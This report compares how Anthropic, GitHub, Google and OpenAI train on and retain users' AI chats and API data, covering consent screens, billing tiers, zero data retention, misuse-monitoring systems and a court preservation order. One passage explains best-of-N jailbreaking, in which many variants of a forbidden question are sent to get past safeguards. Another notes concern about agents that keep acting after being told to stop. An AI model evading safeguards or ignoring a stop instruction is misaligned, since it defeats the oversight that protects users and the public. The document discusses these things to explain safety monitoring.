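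TechCrunch's *Anthropic users face a new choice* described the earlier promise as automatic deletion from Anthropic's back-end systems within 30 days. In Anthropic's current help article, the 30 days is the time it takes to clear a chat after the user deletes it. Someone who has turned sharing off and wants a conversation gone should therefore delete it rather than assume it will disappear after a month.

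According to heise online's *Opt-out required*, Anthropic justified the longer period by saying that models released now began development 18 to 24 months earlier, and that consistent data over a longer time makes their behaviour more stable. That is a good reason to keep training data for more than 30 days, but a weaker one for keeping it for five years, which would cover two or three development cycles of that length.

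Tying training to retention also prevents users from choosing a reasonable middle option, such as allowing training with a one-year retention limit. A user might want this if they are happy to help improve Claude but don't want a copy of their chats to exist in 2030. They can delete conversations one at a time, but this also withdraws those conversations from future training.

The new terms applied to old chats only if the user resumed them. Suppose the man with the headaches first described his symptoms to Claude in July 2025, when Anthropic would not have trained on an ordinary chat. In November, with the switch on, he reopens that conversation to ask what to expect from the specialist. Anthropic can now use it for training, apparently including his earlier remarks about his wife and her mother, because the company counts the entire related conversation as usable data. If he had asked the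 question in a new chat, the old one would have remained excluded from training.

If he then notices the switch and turns it off, Anthropic will stop using his new and previous chats in future training. This goes further than OpenAI's switch, which applies only to new conversations. But Anthropic doesn't remove his data from models it has already trained or from training runs already under way, so the longer he leaves the switch on, the more of his chats may be used in training that turning it off won't undo.

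He can also open an incognito chat, which Anthropic doesn't use to improve Claude even if sharing is on. If Claude reads his hospital letter through a connector (a link to an outside service such as Google Drive), Anthropic leaves the raw file out of its training data, but the text becomes part of the chat if he pastes it into the conversation.

As at OpenAI, rating a reply overrides the opt-out for that conversation. Anthropic separates the feedback from the user's ID and doesn't combine it with their other chats. It now keeps feedback for less time than it did in July 2024, when the retention period was 10 years.

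According to *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic removes the link between the user's ID and chats shared through the setting, and runs tools that filter or obscure sensitive data. The article gives no figure for how much the tools miss. They may well catch an email address or a phone number, but a husband's account of his mother-in-law's diagnosis is harder to recognise as sensitive because it may contain no name or number.

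### The consent screen

Existing users saw the choice in a pop-up headed "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies". Hayden Field, in The Verge (2025), described a big black "Accept" button with the training switch below it in smaller print, already on. Users could press "Not now" to postpone the decision. To refuse training, they had to turn off a switch labelled "You can help improve Claude", according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025).

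Field warned that many people would press "Accept" without reading the rest. Designers call an interface a dark pattern if it steers people towards a choice they might not make if asked plainly. This screen has some of the usual features. Its heading announced an update to the terms, which most people accept without a thought, and one button both accepted those terms and confirmed the training setting. Someone who wanted to get past the pop-up to ask Claude about a headache would have agreed to training by pressing its most prominent button.

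In Anthropic's defence, the switch was on the same screen as the button, not behind a link or in a settings menu. Existing users had to answer the question to keep using Claude, and anyone could change their answer later. Many companies change their terms with much less notice.

Even so, the criticism of the preset switch seems fair. Anthropic can't tell whether someone who pressed "Accept" wanted to share their chats or just wanted the pop-up to go away. It was already making everyone answer, so it could have offered equally prominent buttons to share or refuse at no extra trouble to users, though it would probably have received less data.

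European law may help explain why Anthropic could use a preset switch. A pre-ticked box does not count as consent under the GDPR, but the law also lets companies use personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" that people's rights don't outweigh. Wheeler noted that, in its update, Anthropic cited a legitimate interest in ensuring that AI has a positive effect on society. Relying on this basis would let the company train on chats unless users opted out, though a regulator could still decide that users' rights outweigh that interest.

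### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. It expected people's chats and coding sessions to make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. It also expected this data to improve its detection of scams and other misuse, and to make its systems less likely to flag harmless conversations.

The safety reason has some merit. Anthropic could already train on flagged chats, but those were only the conversations its systems had picked out. A wider sample would help the company learn which harmless questions it was wrongly flagging and which scams it was missing. For example, ordinary questions about painkillers could help train a classifier not to flag similar ones.

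Outside observers put more weight on competition. Antonio Pita, who teaches computing at the Open University of Catalonia, argued in UOC's *Anthropic da un giro en la privacidad* that refusing to train on users' chats had put Anthropic at a disadvantage in a race where every small improvement counts. He also thought the decision would hurt its reputation, because the refusal had helped set the company apart from its rivals. When TechCrunch asked what had prompted the decision, Anthropic referred it to the announcement.

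These reasons explain why Anthropic wanted the data, but not why it needed the data from individuals rather than businesses. A programmer at a bank presumably produces coding sessions as useful as those of a programmer at home, and a company's employees can also trigger mistaken safety flags. Anthropic exempted business customers because they have different contracts.

### Why the Max plan doesn't help

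Max, Anthropic's most expensive individual plan, has the same training default and five-year retention period as the free plan. Anthropic could have used the 2025 change to sell privacy to individuals as a premium feature, by keeping its old promise for Max subscribers and training only on free users' chats. Instead, it withdrew the promise from all three plans at once.

Which rule applies depends on the contract. Anthropic's Consumer Terms cover Free, Pro and Max, while its Commercial Terms cover the API and the Team and Enterprise plans. Claude Code appears under both. A freelance programmer who signs in to Claude Code with a Max subscription shares her sessions for training by default. If she runs the same tool through the API, Anthropic doesn't train on them. According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic also normally deletes API prompts and replies automatically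 within 30 days.

A business that buys Claude Pro also gets the consumer terms, not the commercial ones, because Anthropic's Consumer Terms cover Pro whether an individual or an "entity" uses it. If a two-person accountancy firm buys Pro for its office, Anthropic will train on the firm's chats about its clients' affairs unless someone turns off the training setting.

Belonging to an organisation can also reduce a person's privacy from their employer. If someone signs up with a work email address, Anthropic may link their account to the employer's enterprise account, and the employer's administrator may then be able to read the contents of the person's account. Anthropic promises to tell the user first, unless the employer is responsible for telling them or has already done so. An employee who wants to keep a medical question from her manager may prefer a personal account with sharing turned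 off, even though the company account has the better training default.

### GitHub does the same for programmers

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, adopted nearly the same division between plans the following spring. On 24 April 2026, it began training its models on individuals' interactions with GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, which is separate from the general Copilot chatbot. This applied to the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless users opted out. Help Net Security's *GitHub jumps on the bandwagon and will use your data to train AI* (2026) reported that the Business and Enterprise plans were exempt.

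GitHub's reasons resembled Anthropic's, but it offered some evidence for them. It had already trained on Microsoft employees' interactions and reported that programmers then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages, according to Rob Thubron's *GitHub Copilot will use your data for AI training by default*. GitHub also promised that people who opted out would keep all their features, and it carried over the choices of those who had opted out of an earlier data-collection setting.

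Anthropic made everyone answer a question, however badly framed, whereas GitHub enrolled individual users automatically. A Pro+ subscriber who missed the news could therefore become a source of training data without making a choice.

GitHub does not train on code merely stored in a private repository, the project folder where a programmer keeps it. But when the programmer uses Copilot there, GitHub may collect the prompts, the suggestions and the code around the cursor. By default, it learns from this data if the programmer owns the project, but not if the repository belongs to an enterprise.

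ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* reported that the exemption also covers student and teacher accounts. Student accounts therefore have a more protective default than paid Pro+ accounts.

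## Google: free and paid access to the same models

OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on API traffic by default, however little the customer spends. Google's rule depends on whether the developer has set up billing. A developer in the United States can use some Gemini models through Google's API for free, but Google may then train on what she sends. If she links a billing account and sends the same prompts to the same model, Google promises not to train on them. By contrast, paying for any of OpenAI's or Anthropic's individual plans doesn't change the rule on training.

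### What billing changes

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March, separate "Unpaid Services" from "Paid Services". Google uses prompts and replies from the unpaid services to improve and develop its products, services and machine learning technologies. Human reviewers "may read, annotate, and process" this text, but Google first disconnects it from the developer's account, API key and project. Google also tells developers not to submit sensitive, confidential or personal information to the unpaid services.

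On paid services, Google "doesn't use your prompts" or the replies "to improve our products", and it handles both as a data processor. The current terms appear stable, since ConductAtlas' *gemini api terms of service*, captured on 21 October, still showed the March date.

Google began to distinguish between paid and unpaid use in 2024. In March, a data clause let Google use whatever developers submitted through the API to develop its products. By May, Google had written separate rules for unpaid use.

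Under these terms, access to the API counts as paid only if it runs through a cloud project with an active billing account. Google AI Studio, the website where developers try out the models, can count as paid even when Google charges nothing for it, as long as the developer's account has access to a project with active billing or is a Workspace enterprise account. A student with access to her laboratory's project would apparently qualify without spending her own money.

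Developers have found this confusing. In a thread on Google's forum, *Clarification on Gemini API Free Tier vs. Paid Tier after Billing Activation*, one asked whether linking a billing account would protect his data even if he stayed within the free limits. The current terms suggest it would, because they refer to the project's billing status, not the charge for each request. On its billing page, Google also advises developers to move to a paid tier, by linking a billing account and prepaying, to get higher limits, use more advanced models, and "ensure your prompts and responses are not used to improve Google products".

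Under the terms, American developers cannot opt out of training and stay on the free tier, whereas anyone on ChatGPT's free plan can turn training off.

Google still logs paid prompts and replies for an unspecified "limited period of time" to detect prohibited use and meet legal obligations. If the developer lets Gemini use Google Search, Google stores the prompts and output for 30 days. It also keeps account details and usage records, such as the number of tokens in each request, under separate terms that make it a data controller.

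Paying developers can also give up the protection. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes an optional log for projects with billing that keeps requests for up to 55 days. Google doesn't use the log to improve its products, but developers can save parts of it as a dataset and share it. The unpaid terms then apply to that dataset, and Google may train models on it.

### Free use in Europe

For developers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, Google applies its data terms for paid services to everything, including AI Studio and the free API allowance, "even though they are offered free of charge". Google therefore already runs a free version of this service without using the data to improve its products, but only for developers in these places.

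Google doesn't explain the exception in its terms. Data protection law is a likely reason, because the GDPR applies throughout the European Economic Area, and Britain and Switzerland have similar laws. But the law doesn't seem to force every company to make the same exception. Meta trains on British users' Muse conversations unless they turn training off, and Anthropic relies on legitimate interest as the legal basis for its own opt-out default.

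A second European rule requires developers to use paid services for any app they make available to people in these places, wherever the developers are. An app can send Google personal information from people who have never accepted its terms. Google may have decided that using such data to improve its products carried too much legal risk in Europe, though this is an inference from the two rules, and Google has not given this explanation itself.

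The second rule could protect the man with the headaches if he lived in France and typed his worries into a small journaling app built on Gemini. The developer would have to pay for the API, so Google wouldn't use the man's words to improve its products unless the developer chose to share them. In the United States, the developer could use the free tier, and the man's main protection would be Google's warning against submitting personal information.

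The European exception is weaker evidence of what Google could afford elsewhere. If Google couldn't learn from any of the traffic, it might reduce its free allowances, or it might keep them the same and accept having less data. It hasn't published figures that would show which would happen.

### A thousand requests in two countries

Suppose a student is testing a program that summarises articles. She sends 1,000 requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash, each with 1,000 tokens of input, or roughly 750 English words. Google bills each reply as 500 output tokens, including any reasoning. She uses no paid extras and sends no personal information.

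Google offers this model free within certain limits. On the standard paid tier, it charges $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens until 31 December 2026. At those rates, her 1 million input tokens and 500,000 output tokens cost about $2.63 before tax.

| Where she is | Tier | Cost | Can Google use the text to improve its products? | Can reviewers read it for that purpose? |
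|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Free | $0 | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Paid | $2.63 | No | No |
| France | Free | $0 | No | No |
| France | Paid | $2.63 | No | No |

A developer in France who pays gets higher limits and the right to offer her finished program to the public there, but no better protection against Google training on her data. For a developer in the United States, paying also stops Google from using her data to develop its products.

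The American student needs more than the amount of the bill to get started, because Google requires a minimum prepayment of $5, according to LSDI's *Google porta in AI Studio la gestione dei crediti Cloud*, an Italian report from November 2026. She would have $2.37 left for later requests. Google will double the model's price on 1 January 2027, so the same test will then cost $5.25.

A more capable model costs more, but the same data rule applies. *Release* (Willison, 2026) lists the prices for Gemini 4 Argon from 1 December. At those prices, her 1,000 requests would cost $14.

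Five dollars is not much for a software company, and paying it makes sense for most developers with confidential material. It may be a bigger obstacle for a student without a bank card, or for a volunteer who doesn't want to risk further charges on an experiment. Free-tier limits are less likely to stop them. The forum thread listed limits of 15 requests a minute and 1,000 a day for an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which would allow this test to finish in a little over an hour.

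The $2.63 pays for computing that Google otherwise gives away, higher limits, and the data promise. Google sells these together, so the bill doesn't show how much of the money is for that promise.

### A half-price tier for customers who share data

A newer offer comes closer to separating the two. TrustList's software directory entry *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026) describes an invitation-only tier, Contributor, for the Gemini model that Google released on 12 November. Standard customers pay $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. Contributor customers pay half as much and let Google use their request data to improve its products.

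If the directory is right, the student's 1,000 requests would cost $5.25 on the standard tier and about $2.63 if she were a Contributor, so sharing the data would save her roughly a quarter of a cent per request. As with OpenAI's free tokens, the developer would get the discount even if her app's users wrote the words.

According to TrustList, Google also gives the same 50 per cent discount on its Batch and Flex tiers, without using the data to improve its products. Batch processing suits work that can wait, so a developer who doesn't need immediate answers can save as much without letting Google use their data this way. Contributor would therefore mainly appeal to those who want both a low price and a quick reply.

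### Keep Activity in the Gemini app

Google intends the API for developers and excludes consumer use in its terms. Most people use the Gemini app instead, where they can refuse training without paying but lose their saved history if they do.

While the Keep Activity setting is on, Google stores users' chats in their accounts, where they can review and delete them. Google may also use the chats to improve its models and select some for human review. When users turn the setting off, new chats no longer appear in their history. Google still stores these chats for up to 72 hours but doesn't review them or use them to improve its AI models, according to a statement quoted in HotHardware's *Google Responds To Privacy Concern Backlash About Gemini AI Data Collection*.

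Google says it needs the 72 hours to provide the service, keep it safe and secure, and process any feedback the user sends. Some temporary storage is reasonable, since Gemini couldn't follow a conversation if it lost each message immediately. Google doesn't explain why it needs three days rather than one.

Losing the history matters most to people who use an assistant for something that goes on for weeks. The man with the headaches may want to show a specialist what he wrote about his first symptoms. He would have that record if Keep Activity were on, but a reviewer might read it. If the setting were off, he would have to copy the conversation somewhere else before closing it.

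He could instead leave the setting on and delete the chat after his appointment, but this works only if no reviewer has handled it. Google keeps copies of reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Google (2025) says in its privacy guide for the app that it may keep related information with these copies, such as the user's language, device type and location. He has no practical way to find such a copy or request it specifically.

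Shortening the storage period from 18 months to three has the same weakness, because a reviewer could see a chat well before the three months end. To keep a chat away from reviewers, the user has to turn the setting off before starting the chat.

For a single embarrassing question, Google's design probably protects the user better than OpenAI's. A Gemini user who turns Keep Activity off leaves much less behind, while an OpenAI user who refuses training may still have years of conversations on the company's servers. But many people want to keep their chats and also keep them out of training, and OpenAI's training switch shows that a provider can offer both.

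People who turn off Keep Activity now lose fewer Gemini features. HotHardware reported that they can use Gemini with their phone's calls and messages, WhatsApp and system tools, which Google previously prevented. One personalisation feature may also no longer require the setting. In April 2026 Google removed a line from its privacy notice saying that the feature required Keep Activity, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, an automated change log.

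According to the same log, Google's notice changed in March to cover chats imported from other AI services. Google can use these chats to personalise Gemini and improve its services, including by training models. Someone who had opted out of model training at Anthropic could unintentionally undo that choice by moving their old conversations to Gemini.

### What a Google AI subscription changes

Subscribing to the app as an individual doesn't remove the trade-off. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* is a Pro subscriber's account of seeing that warning. When he turned the activity setting off, he found that he would lose features, just as a free user does.

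Google's paid app plans mainly offer better models and more use of them. From 9 October 2026, Google restricted free users to Flash-Lite, its most basic model, according to *יש לכם מנוי בסיסי או חינמי בג'מיני?*, a report by the Israeli news site ynet. Subscribers to Google AI Plus kept the middle model, Flash, but were due to lose the more powerful Pro model. The more expensive AI Pro and Ultra plans kept all three. In Israel, AI Pro cost 74.90 shekels a month and Ultra cost 390.

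Free users regained some access in November. Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen with faster AI execution* reported that Google sometimes selects the new model for them automatically, while subscribers can choose it themselves. When a free user gets Hydrogen, the same Keep Activity rule can apply to them as to a subscriber who paid to choose the model.

AI Pro and Ultra do include a route to the paid API terms, since subscribers receive monthly cloud credits that they can spend on the Gemini API. Muthukrishnan and Odoom (2026) announced in *Claim your Google Cloud Credits in Google AI Studio* that subscribers could claim the credits and link billing in one place. Subscribers still need an active billing account and the $5 prepayment, as LSDI notes, and can't share the credits with their family.

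If an American subscriber enters a prompt in the Gemini app with Keep Activity on, Google can therefore use it to improve its products, but it won't use the same prompt for that purpose if she sends it through her billed API project.

### Gemini at work and school

Members of organisations that use Google Workspace, Google's package of email, documents and other software, can save chats without the usual training and review, which individual subscribers can't do. In its Google Workspace privacy guide, Google promises that, without permission, no human will review their content and it won't use that content to train generative models outside the customer's domain (the organisation's own part of Workspace).

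Smaller customers can get this protection too. Google has included the protected Gemini app in editions from Business Starter to Enterprise Plus, as well as Frontline and Nonprofits. A charity worker can therefore have more privacy by default than someone who pays for Google AI Ultra at home.

The promise also covers the material Gemini reads while helping with work. According to *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, Google does not use emails and documents to train the models behind Gemini and Search outside Workspace unless it has permission. Google may still use anonymised or aggregated records of smaller actions, such as whether people accept a spelling suggestion, to improve features within Workspace.

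On a work or school account, the organisation's administrator controls the Gemini activity settings, including how long chats are kept. Google warns members that they may be unable to change the retention period or even see what it is.

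## Zero data retention: who can get it and what it leaves out

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all keep API prompts for a limited period even when they don't train on them, normally up to 30 days at OpenAI and Anthropic. Zero data retention (ZDR) stops most of this storage. Providers give ZDR only to customers they approve, and in June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering it by default on its most capable models.

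### One request under three arrangements

Suppose a small charity runs an online advice service for people with unexplained symptoms, and its software sends each question to an OpenAI model through the API. A man writes in about his headaches. OpenAI won't train on his message unless the charity has opted in, but OpenAI's developer documentation describes two places where the exchange can remain.

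OpenAI's abuse monitoring log can contain a user's message, the reply, and the results from the classifiers that checked them. OpenAI keeps this log for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs the data to protect its services or other people.

The other is what OpenAI calls application state, which is data a feature saves so that the customer's software can use it later. If the charity uses the Responses API, one of the interfaces for requesting a reply, OpenAI saves the response data for at least 30 days by default. The charity's programmer can prevent this without anyone's approval by setting the "store" option to false in each request, but she can't turn off the log.

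Modified Abuse Monitoring, which requires OpenAI's approval, keeps users' words out of the abuse monitoring log. It doesn't affect application state, so OpenAI still saves the model's response unless the developer turns storage off.

Like Modified Abuse Monitoring, ZDR keeps the man's words out of the log. It also treats "store" as false, even if the charity's software is set to save the response. The two arrangements differ less than their names suggest, because a programmer with Modified Abuse Monitoring can get nearly the same result by setting "store" to false herself. ZDR also protects the man if she forgets to.

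| | Default | Modified Abuse Monitoring | ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply in the abuse monitoring log | Up to 30 days | No, with a rare exception for images and files | No, with the same exception |
| Saved response in the Responses API | At least 30 days, unless the customer turns saving off | Same as default | Not saved |
| Uploaded files and stored conversations | Until the customer deletes them | Same as default | Same as default |
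| OpenAI's approval needed | No | Yes | Yes |

### Features that still store data

Turning on ZDR doesn't stop a customer from using features that depend on storage. OpenAI's documentation marks these as ineligible and warns that they may still keep data:

- Conversations, assistant threads and agents that OpenAI stores on its servers.
- Uploaded files, and vector stores, which are collections of documents that a model can search.
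- Batches of requests for later processing, evaluations and jobs that customise a model.
- Custom voices.

In most of these cases, the data stays until the customer deletes it. If the man attaches his hospital letter and the charity's software puts it in OpenAI's file storage, the letter stays there despite ZDR. The programmer could set an expiry date for the file or send the letter as part of the request instead.

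Some eligible features also keep data briefly. OpenAI stores spoken replies for an hour so a conversation can continue, and holds the results of background requests for about ten minutes so the customer can collect them. Prompt caching, which avoids processing the same text again, can leave encrypted data on the machine for up to 24 hours. If the charity connects the model to another company's tool, that company's retention rules apply to whatever the tool receives.

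The exception for suspected child sexual abuse material applies to every customer. OpenAI scans images and files when they arrive, and if its classifier flags an image, the company keeps it for manual review whatever the customer's retention settings. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that American law requires the company to report apparent abuse material. Classifiers make mistakes, so a clinic that sends photographs of a child's rash can't be certain that no one at OpenAI will see them.

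### Who qualifies

OpenAI requires prior approval for Modified Abuse Monitoring and zero data retention, and tells customers to ask its sales team whether they are eligible. Its documentation mentions "additional requirements" without listing them, and does not state a minimum spend. Approved customers become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies, and for meeting any legal duties to moderate or report content.

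Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that ZDR doesn't apply to OpenAI's consumer plans (Free, Go, Plus and Pro), so subscribers can't get it even by paying for Pro. An individual or the charity could open an API account and apply, but neither can know in advance whether OpenAI will agree. The sales team has an obvious reason to spend its time on larger customers, though OpenAI doesn't say that it turns small ones away.

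OpenAI lets API customers choose a region for storing their data, but for any region except the United States they first need approval for one of its retention controls. A British charity that wanted its data stored in the UK would therefore need this approval even if it didn't mind OpenAI keeping logs for 30 days. OpenAI also charges 10 per cent more for using regional endpoints with eligible models released since 5 March 2026.

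Anthropic's ZDR covers the API and Claude Code for organisations that have arranged it. It doesn't cover the Claude chat window in the Enterprise plan, which uses standard retention, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A bank could have ZDR for its own software while Anthropic stored the questions its staff typed into the chat window.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

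On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and a more restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, and required 30 days of data retention for both. The rule applies to what Anthropic calls covered models, those whose abilities would make misuse more dangerous. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, the latest being Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, added on 9 November. Customers with ZDR can keep it for other Claude models.

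The rule follows the models onto the big cloud platforms, where many companies buy access to Claude. An organisation that already has ZDR must do the following before it can use a covered model under the standard terms:

| Where it gets Claude | What it must do | Where the retained data is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Turn on retention for a chosen workspace | With Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Turn on retention for a chosen workspace | With Anthropic |
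| Amazon Bedrock | Enable retention | In Amazon's cloud |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Enable retention | In Google's cloud |
| Microsoft Foundry | Use a separate Azure subscription without ZDR | Not specified by Anthropic |

Anthropic says its staff can't read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. A log records each time they do, and they can't alter it. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The company's general policy allows it to keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

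Individuals on Free, Pro and Max noticed no difference, because Anthropic already stored their chats. For nearly three months, a bank that wanted to use Fable 5 had to accept data storage much as individuals did, although Anthropic still didn't train on the bank's data.

### Why a provider might need records

Anthropic argues that some attacks can't be detected from any single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one will get past the safeguards. If a system discards each request after checking it, it can't detect the similarity between the 300th request and the 299 before it.

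A provider might catch that attack by counting blocked requests without keeping their text. Counting wouldn't work for an example that OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in another asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question looks like ordinary research, so the provider may have no blocked requests to count and would have to compare what the questions said.

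Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved criminals using stolen company credentials, so attacks can still come from a trustworthy customer's account. OpenAI also wants to detect agents that keep acting after a user has told them to stop. These are plausible reasons to look at more than one request at a time, although neither company says in its announcement how many attacks stored conversations have helped it catch.

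Many customers objected to retention even though they understood the reason for it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that regulated businesses in particular found it difficult to use models with retention. A business that adds a vendor that stores sensitive data may have to notify every client and change contracts. Some material, such as privileged legal documents and drug safety reports, also comes with strict rules about who may read it, so a review by Anthropic's staff could itself be a problem.

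DeepLearning.AI's article reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. It also reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on reasoning puzzles, didn't run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic would have stored the foundation's secret questions. In an August risk report, which Axios quoted, Anthropic had predicted that customers used to ZDR would dislike the retention rule, and that its business might suffer if competitors didn't adopt the same rule.

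### OpenAI's alternative

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI instead promised to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its frontier models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across requests without showing their content to OpenAI staff.

Suppose the charity uses the version for ZDR customers, and someone steals its API credentials to plan an attack on a company. The system would work roughly like this:

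1. OpenAI's existing safeguards check each request as it arrives.
2. The prompts and replies go into storage that the charity controls.
3. Automated systems examine related requests together and notice, for instance, that harmless-looking questions add up to preparations for a break-in.
4. OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, and the charity receives the full alert.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act, for example by restricting the account. If the charity wants to appeal or explain, it can choose to share the relevant conversations.

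The prompts still have to be stored somewhere. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains something. He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wants the customer to keep the case material and the provider to keep the alert. OpenAI's approach therefore leaves the investigation to the customer.

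A bank with a security department can do that work. The charity may have one part-time technician, who would have to set up the storage, protect it and interpret any alerts. The change could even reduce privacy in one respect for the man with the headaches. Under ordinary ZDR, the charity could decide to keep no copy of his message. With Private Safety Processing, the charity has to store the message long enough for the software to compare it with others, and a small charity may be easier to hack than OpenAI.

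OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By November, its developer documentation listed "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" as an arrangement customers could set up and referred to a guide and an appendix of the white paper. That suggests OpenAI had delivered at least part of what it promised, but the documentation doesn't show when the rollout began or how many customers had joined. It still lists ordinary ZDR separately.

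The same documentation contains two exceptions that make the August promise less firm. OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ZDR for specific customers if it tells them in writing beforehand. It can then apply either of these arrangements:

- Under Private Retention, formerly called "Eyes Off", OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs on infrastructure that it manages. No person reviews the content unless the law requires it.
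- Under Safety Retention, OpenAI can keep content that its classifiers flag, and its reviewers can read it. OpenAI limits this to cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

In August, OpenAI said customers would control the encryption keys for any content it stored for them. In its November summary of Private Retention, OpenAI says the logs are encrypted but doesn't say who holds the keys.

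Anthropic's and OpenAI's retention policies are more similar than the headlines implied. Anthropic requires retention on its strongest models but makes exceptions for some customers, while OpenAI offers zero data retention to approved customers but reserves the right to withdraw it from some of them. OpenAI's arrangement is still better for most customers with confidential data, because they can use the newest models without first asking for an exception.

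### Anthropic's partial retreat

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system similar to OpenAI's. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud account, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software looks for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and sends any alerts to the customer. Customers can also choose fully automated review, so that no Anthropic employee needs to read the conversations.

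Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributed the change to pressure from large customers. The headline overstates the change, since 30-day retention was still the default in November, including for the new Fable 5.2. The Stack described the new system more precisely, saying that customers still have to store data that Anthropic can monitor but can keep it in their own cloud.

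Anthropic doesn't charge for the system. Customers who use their own storage pay their cloud provider to store, read, write and move the data. The bill may be trivial for a bank and might not be large for the charity, but someone at the charity would still have to configure the account.

Anthropic planned to introduce the safeguards in phases during the autumn, and in the meantime it has offered eligible customers temporary ZDR on the Fable models. Anthropic or the customer's cloud provider contacts organisations that qualify, and others can fill in a form. The offer covers only a customer's "own internal business applications". The charity's advice service is for the public, so it probably wouldn't qualify, even if the charity could get ZDR for staff-only software. Anthropic can change or withdraw the offer at any time.

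This offer is hard to reconcile with the claim in Anthropic's August report that retention was essential. Large, well-known companies may be less likely to misuse a model deliberately, but Anthropic warned about criminals who steal such companies' credentials. Anthropic may have decided that its real-time checks were good enough for a few months with customers it knew, or that losing those customers was the bigger risk.

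Large companies also had far more influence over the solution than individuals or charities. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider systemically important. Individuals' chats were already being stored, and neither company has offered individuals a version of the new system.

### What a customer can check

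An approved OpenAI customer can see its retention setting in its account and choose a different one for each project. The charity's programmer can test whether a saved response is available after a request. If the charity keeps the data in its own cloud account, it can also control who has access and log each time a person or program reads the files.

A customer can't see whether a copy remains in OpenAI's internal logs, or tell from its own records what a provider's monitoring software does with a conversation after opening it. DeepLearning.AI's article points out that promising employees can't see the data is different from promising the company's systems can't. The software has to decrypt the text to analyse it, wherever the text is stored. When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its new system or the specific criteria it uses to judge content unsafe.

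Customers who praised the systems in the companies' own announcements had often helped design them. Wells Fargo, for example, welcomed an arrangement in which it keeps the logs and the keys while Anthropic runs the detection. The bank's security team presumably examined the design closely, but smaller customers can't see what it found.

Better technical evidence may be possible. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues for combining encryption with confidential computing (hardware designed to keep a machine's operator from reading the data) and remote attestation. Remote attestation gives the customer cryptographic proof of which software a server is running, so the customer can check that it is the version whose behaviour the provider has described. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems. A provider may need to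 change its monitoring software quickly when a new kind of attack appears, and customers then have to check each new version or trust someone else to do it.

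## Court cases in which the type of account mattered

Providers that promise to delete chats usually make an exception for legal obligations. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted from most ChatGPT accounts. In February 2026 another judge of the same court cited Anthropic's privacy policy when he let prosecutors read a defendant's conversations with Claude. The type of account made a large difference in the OpenAI case, but would probably have made little difference in the Claude case.

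### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times, eight regional newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They say OpenAI trained its models on their articles and that people use ChatGPT to read those articles without paying. They wanted to search OpenAI's output logs, which record users' prompts and ChatGPT's replies, for evidence.

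In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, refused to make OpenAI keep every log. She asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May she still had no clear answer. *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), her order of 13 May, directed the company to preserve all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for their deletion or a privacy law required it.

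Three days later Wang refused to reconsider, and repeated a hypothetical she had put to OpenAI in January. In it, someone uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete all their chats. If many people did that, a sample of the remaining chats would understate how often ChatGPT copied articles.

In its formal objection, OpenAI (2025) answered that the newspapers had no evidence of anyone behaving this way, and that it already had tens of billions of retained chats for them to sample. It also said they had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994 per cent of the data would be irrelevant to their claims.

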